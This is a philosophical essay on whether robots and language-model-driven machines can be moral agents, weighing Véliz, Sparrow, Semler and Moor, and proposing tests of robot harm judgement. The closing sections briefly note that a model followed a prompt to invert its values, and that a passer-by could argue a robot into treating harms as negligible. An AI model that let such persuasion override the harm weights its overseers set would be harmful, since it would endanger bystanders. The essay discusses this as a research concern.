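Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that Moor's explicit and full agents are really one class, because nothing can do what explicit agents do without being able to feel. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for what it does.
2. Something is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
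3. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. So a robot without feelings is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

One of Véliz's examples is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says the person's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, since the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She describes the values of such a machine as "items on a list", perhaps with a number for their weight, which is close to a literal description of the severity table. She thinks an agent must have felt some pain, but not every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they know what some pain feels like.

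In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that an agent could respond to moral reasons without feeling anything. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would hurt nobody. To respond to the moral reason, he must notice the bystander, count the injury against the short path, and be able to choose differently if the facts were different. People often have feelings while doing these things, but Semler argues that none of the three requires feelings.

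Semler makes a similar argument about the concept of pain. Semler imagines a being that knows everything about pain except what it feels like. It knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. Véliz cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent, as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it.

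Semler's argument seems convincing about knowing of harm, but less so about caring. It relies on a popular theory that defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. By that definition alone, the e-puck might already desire the other robot's safety, which most people would find hard to accept. Semler requires more than this of a moral agent, including the ability to apply moral concepts in sophisticated ways, and doesn't claim that any existing machine qualifies.

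The humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield built meets a very simple version of the three conditions, since it put off its own task only when the other robot was in danger. But it could not evaluate whether its measure of danger was a good one. Véliz raises the same problem about software that finds vulnerable people and shows them advertisements for expensive, low-quality colleges without assessing whether it should. This objection is separate from the one about feeling, because a robot might feel pain and still be unable to evaluate its goals, or the reverse.

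### Whose decision it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that ethical decisions belong to particular people in a way that other decisions do not. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything possible, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that gives the same advice as a panel of ethics experts, follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

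Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets an engineer diagnose his car. Brian and Charles act sensibly, but Adam has hardly thought about his father at all. Charles can tell himself that he made a reasonable choice even if the engineer is wrong, whereas Adam, if he comes to think his app was wrong, will feel remorse for a decision that was still his.

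Sparrow concludes that machines can't make ethical decisions of their own, because it makes no sense to imagine them feeling remorse. He doubts this will ever change, because a machine would need a body, a face and a place in people's lives before anyone could tell its real remorse from an imitation. He also thinks a machine can't offer moral advice with any authority, because people give weight to such advice partly for the life the adviser has led, and a machine has no life of that kind.

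On Sparrow's account, if the robot steps in and the bump breaks the person's hip, the decision belongs to the people who designed or used the robot, such as the designer who graded a bump at 4. He accepts that machines can act with more or less respect for people and can be better or worse at achieving goals that people set. He classes Winfield's 2014 experiments as an attempt by people to settle the right decision in advance, not to build a machine that resolves dilemmas by itself. So he and Winfield could probably agree on nearly everything the robot does and disagree only about whether to call it ethical.

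The argument is weaker if the question is only whether a machine can reason about harm. A surgeon who felt no remorse after a fatal mistake would be a worse person for it, but she might still have considered every relevant risk before the operation. Sparrow could reply that reasoning well about ethics involves more than considering every risk. In his view, sentimental or shallow thinking is itself a way of being wrong about an ethical question, not just a cause of error, and it makes no sense to call a machine sentimental or shallow.

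There is less disagreement about what to do when a robot hurts someone. Moor says people could treat the robot as the cause of the harm and repair it. Véliz adds that locking up a robot wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value freedom. She worries that if people start blaming robots, the companies that design and sell them will escape blame and become more careless.

### Rules, judgement and the right reasons

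Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise two objections to autonomous weapons that also bear on other robots. The first is that programmers would have to reproduce human moral judgement in a machine, but nobody can write this judgement down as a set of rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) calls this the anti-codifiability objection.

Véliz illustrates the difficulty with a programmer who doesn't want a robot to make people suffer, and so tells it never to make them cry. Vaccinations make children cry, so the programmer adds an exception, and other cases will require more. The smart home that Dennis and Fisher describe needed a similar repair, because its rules prevented it from turning on the lights to get people out of a fire. One of the robot constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated also grew much longer as it was amended. One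 would expect this growth if the objection is right, but the longer version also agreed with people's judgements more often.

The problem is harder for robots with social jobs. A robot teaching assistant might have to decide which behaviour deserves punishment, and a robot carer might have to decide which of an older person's activities to help with and which to prevent. So far, the robots that researchers have called ethical have worked only in narrow settings, such as an arena with one virtual hole. Calling them ethical may lead people to expect too much of them. Véliz quotes Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, who calls some terms of this kind "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in human concepts that don't apply to the machine.

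Moor replies that people also make ethical decisions without an algorithm that covers every situation. Whatever procedure they use, he sees no reason why a robot couldn't have an equivalent one. Semler adds that the objection concerns how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness, since a machine could deliberate without following a rulebook. The language models in recent robots learn mostly from examples, so the objection applies to them less directly. But what they learn is harder for engineers to inspect than a list of rules, and nobody has shown that it amounts to moral judgement.

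The second objection is that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which disputes the argument, Purves and colleagues think this would make it wrong to deploy the weapons even if the weapons decided as well as humans do. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who makes people uneasy because moral reasons don't move him. But they think other considerations could outweigh the objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

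*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who sometimes act for the wrong reasons, such as hatred. It argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who are only likely to act for the right ones.

The objection is weaker when the robot keeps a person from falling into a hole. A railing would do the same, and nobody minds that a railing has no reasons. But unlike a railing, the robot chooses whom to bump, using severity ratings that a company selected. If the company gave bumps a low severity rating to speed up deliveries, pedestrians could fairly complain about the company's reasons, whether or not the robot has any of its own.

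### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a lower standard for moral agency. According to Véliz, they hold that artificial agents can be moral agents without having minds. A machine acts autonomously if it can change its state without directly responding to something else, and it is morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of. To be morally responsible, it would also need the right intentional states. Floridi and Sanders think their critics confuse identifying a moral agent with evaluating whether it is responsible.

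Véliz answers that a tornado also acts without human help, and that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as something one can praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders' distinction does have a practical use, because an investigator can trace an injury to the robot's controller without blaming the controller, and engineers then know what to repair. But the investigator could do the same with a faulty brake, so the word "moral" adds little unless the controller takes harm into account in some way.

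Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen focus on this ability. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen says their premise was that most machines making harmful decisions "don't even have the means to take those harms into account". He doesn't claim that artificial moral agents would be the same as natural ones, any more than artificial sweeteners are the same as sugars. Winfield's engine meets this modest standard, at least for the harms its designers included. The probability minimiser meets it only in part, because it counts harms but treats a bump and a fall alike.

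Wallach and Allen call this limited goal "functional morality". Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that it is often unclear whether sceptics such as Sparrow and Véliz reject only full moral agency in machines or functional morality too. Sparrow's main arguments are against full moral agency, since he allows that machines can behave better or worse. Véliz has doubts about both. She expects a machine that follows instructions to fail in some situations its designers didn't foresee, because instructions only approximate moral reasons. Experiments could test this prediction, unlike her claim about feeling.

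Moor defends the functional approach by comparing ethics with chess. A chess program isn't conscious, but it plays well because it has the necessary information and processes it well. Véliz replies that people want only results from a chess program, whereas people who have been hurt also want to know who is responsible and whether the harm was intentional. Her reply is a good reason to keep looking for the people responsible for a robot's decisions, but it doesn't show that the robot failed to take harm into account. People could say that the robot took harm into account and still sue the manufacturer.

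### Estimating risk and judging harm

People regularly estimate risk when they make ethical decisions. A doctor does so when recommending an operation with a 2% death rate, as does a driver who slows down outside a school. Using a probability doesn't make either decision less ethical, and ignoring it would probably make the decision worse. Asking whether a robot makes an ethical decision or only estimates risk overlooks the possibility that it does both.

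But a probability has no moral significance by itself. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.5 chance that the person will fall into the hole, and another estimates a 0.5 chance that someone will turn left at the next corner. Both might use the same simulator and number of samples, but only the first estimate gives anyone a reason to intervene, because a fall is bad for the person and a left turn is not. Someone has to judge which outcomes are bad before an estimate can guide a choice. Even a robot that only minimises the probability of harm relies on this judgement, because its designers had to decide which events were harms.

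In robots with hand-written rules or severities, people make this judgement in advance. The robot could still be reasoning ethically, since a new nurse who follows an emergency ward's rules for deciding whom to treat first makes ethical decisions even though others wrote the rules. But the nurse can also notice when the rules would lead her to treat a patient badly, explain what is wrong with them and argue for a change, while a robot that can only apply its severities can't do any of this.

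### Abilities that researchers could test

A tester could look for such abilities in a robot without knowing whether it is conscious. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what people can do if they understand why an act is wrong. They can follow someone else's explanation and give it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and can do both in similar cases. Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness, but doesn't test whether any machine can do it. For robots that might hurt people, five more specific abilities seem worth testing, and recent studies of language models cover some of them.

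A robot should be able to tell a serious harm from a minor one when both are equally likely. A tester could give it two movements, one with a 0.3 chance of brushing someone's sleeve and one with a 0.3 chance of making her fall. A robot that follows the lowest-probability rule cannot choose between them, while one that minimises expected badness chooses correctly if its designers graded the outcomes sensibly. Language models judged severity well in the 2025 study by Jindal and colleagues and the 2026 study by Farag and colleagues, but they were grading descriptions of injuries and hazards, not choosing between movements equally likely to cause harm.

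It is harder to separate harm that the robot causes from harm that it fails to prevent. The tester could describe two accidents with the same injury, one in which the robot knocks someone into the hole and one in which it stands by while the person walks in. The tester could then change the robot's job from delivering parcels to preventing falls, and check whether it judges the second accident differently. A severity table gives both accidents the same score. Richens and colleagues' measure separates them, but only after someone has chosen a default action, and their theorem suggests that a robot can't reliably make up for this by scoring outcomes more finely. The 2025 and 2026 robot benchmarks cover related questions but don't test this distinction. Jindal and colleagues asked how an action would change the risk of injury, and Farag and colleagues counted hazards that a plan caused together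 with those it left in place.

Researchers have done much more to test whether models recognise harms that nobody listed for them. Models score well when a description contains everything relevant, and poorly when they have to explore a home by themselves. But most of these hazards are familiar, and the models were probably trained on text about many of them. A stricter test would use a harm that depends on one person's history. The tester could mention that a resident was once trapped in a lift and panics when anyone blocks her way out, then ask the robot to wait in her doorway. To pass, the robot would have to recognise that standing there, though normally harmless, could distress her.

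Another relevant ability is giving the reason that actually led to the choice. Moor's test relies on persuasive justifications, but he proposed it long before language models could write fluent ones for almost any decision. In their 2026 benchmark, Cui and colleagues graded the risks that models named. Those grades show whether an explanation is correct, but not whether the model relied on it. A tester could check this by changing the fact that the robot gives as its reason. If the robot says it intervened because of the hole, she could cover the hole with a solid plate, leave everything else alone and see whether it still intervenes. She would also need to change facts that the robot didn't mention, such as the person's clothes, because these might have affected the choice too.

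The last ability is revising a weight in response to an argument. Véliz thinks machines lack it, since one can program an algorithm but not persuade it. Suppose a robot grades a bump at 4, and someone tells it that many people on this street have brittle bones and could break a hip if bumped. The robot should raise the grade for this street, perhaps so much that it stands still, and apply the same reasoning to nudging people with a trolley. If someone argues that bumps matter less on Tuesdays, it should leave the grade unchanged. Winfield's engine lacks this ability because it has no way to take in an argument.

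Language models change their answers in response to text, but this is weak evidence that an argument has persuaded them. In the 2025 experiments by Sermanet and colleagues, the model largely followed both a prompt to swap its ideas of good and bad and a constitution that countered it. Neither result shows that the model could distinguish good arguments from bad ones. To test this, researchers would have to give a model sound and unsound arguments of similar length and tone, and check whether only the sound ones changed its grades.

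Even if a robot passed this test, its owner might not want it to use the ability on the street, because a passer-by with a clever argument could talk it into treating bumps as harmless. Moor distinguishes whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether people should let it, using the example of a robot that could choose someone's next meal well, although she would rather choose for herself. A delivery robot could similarly record an objection to its severity numbers and pass it on to the people who set them, but keep using the existing numbers until they decide.
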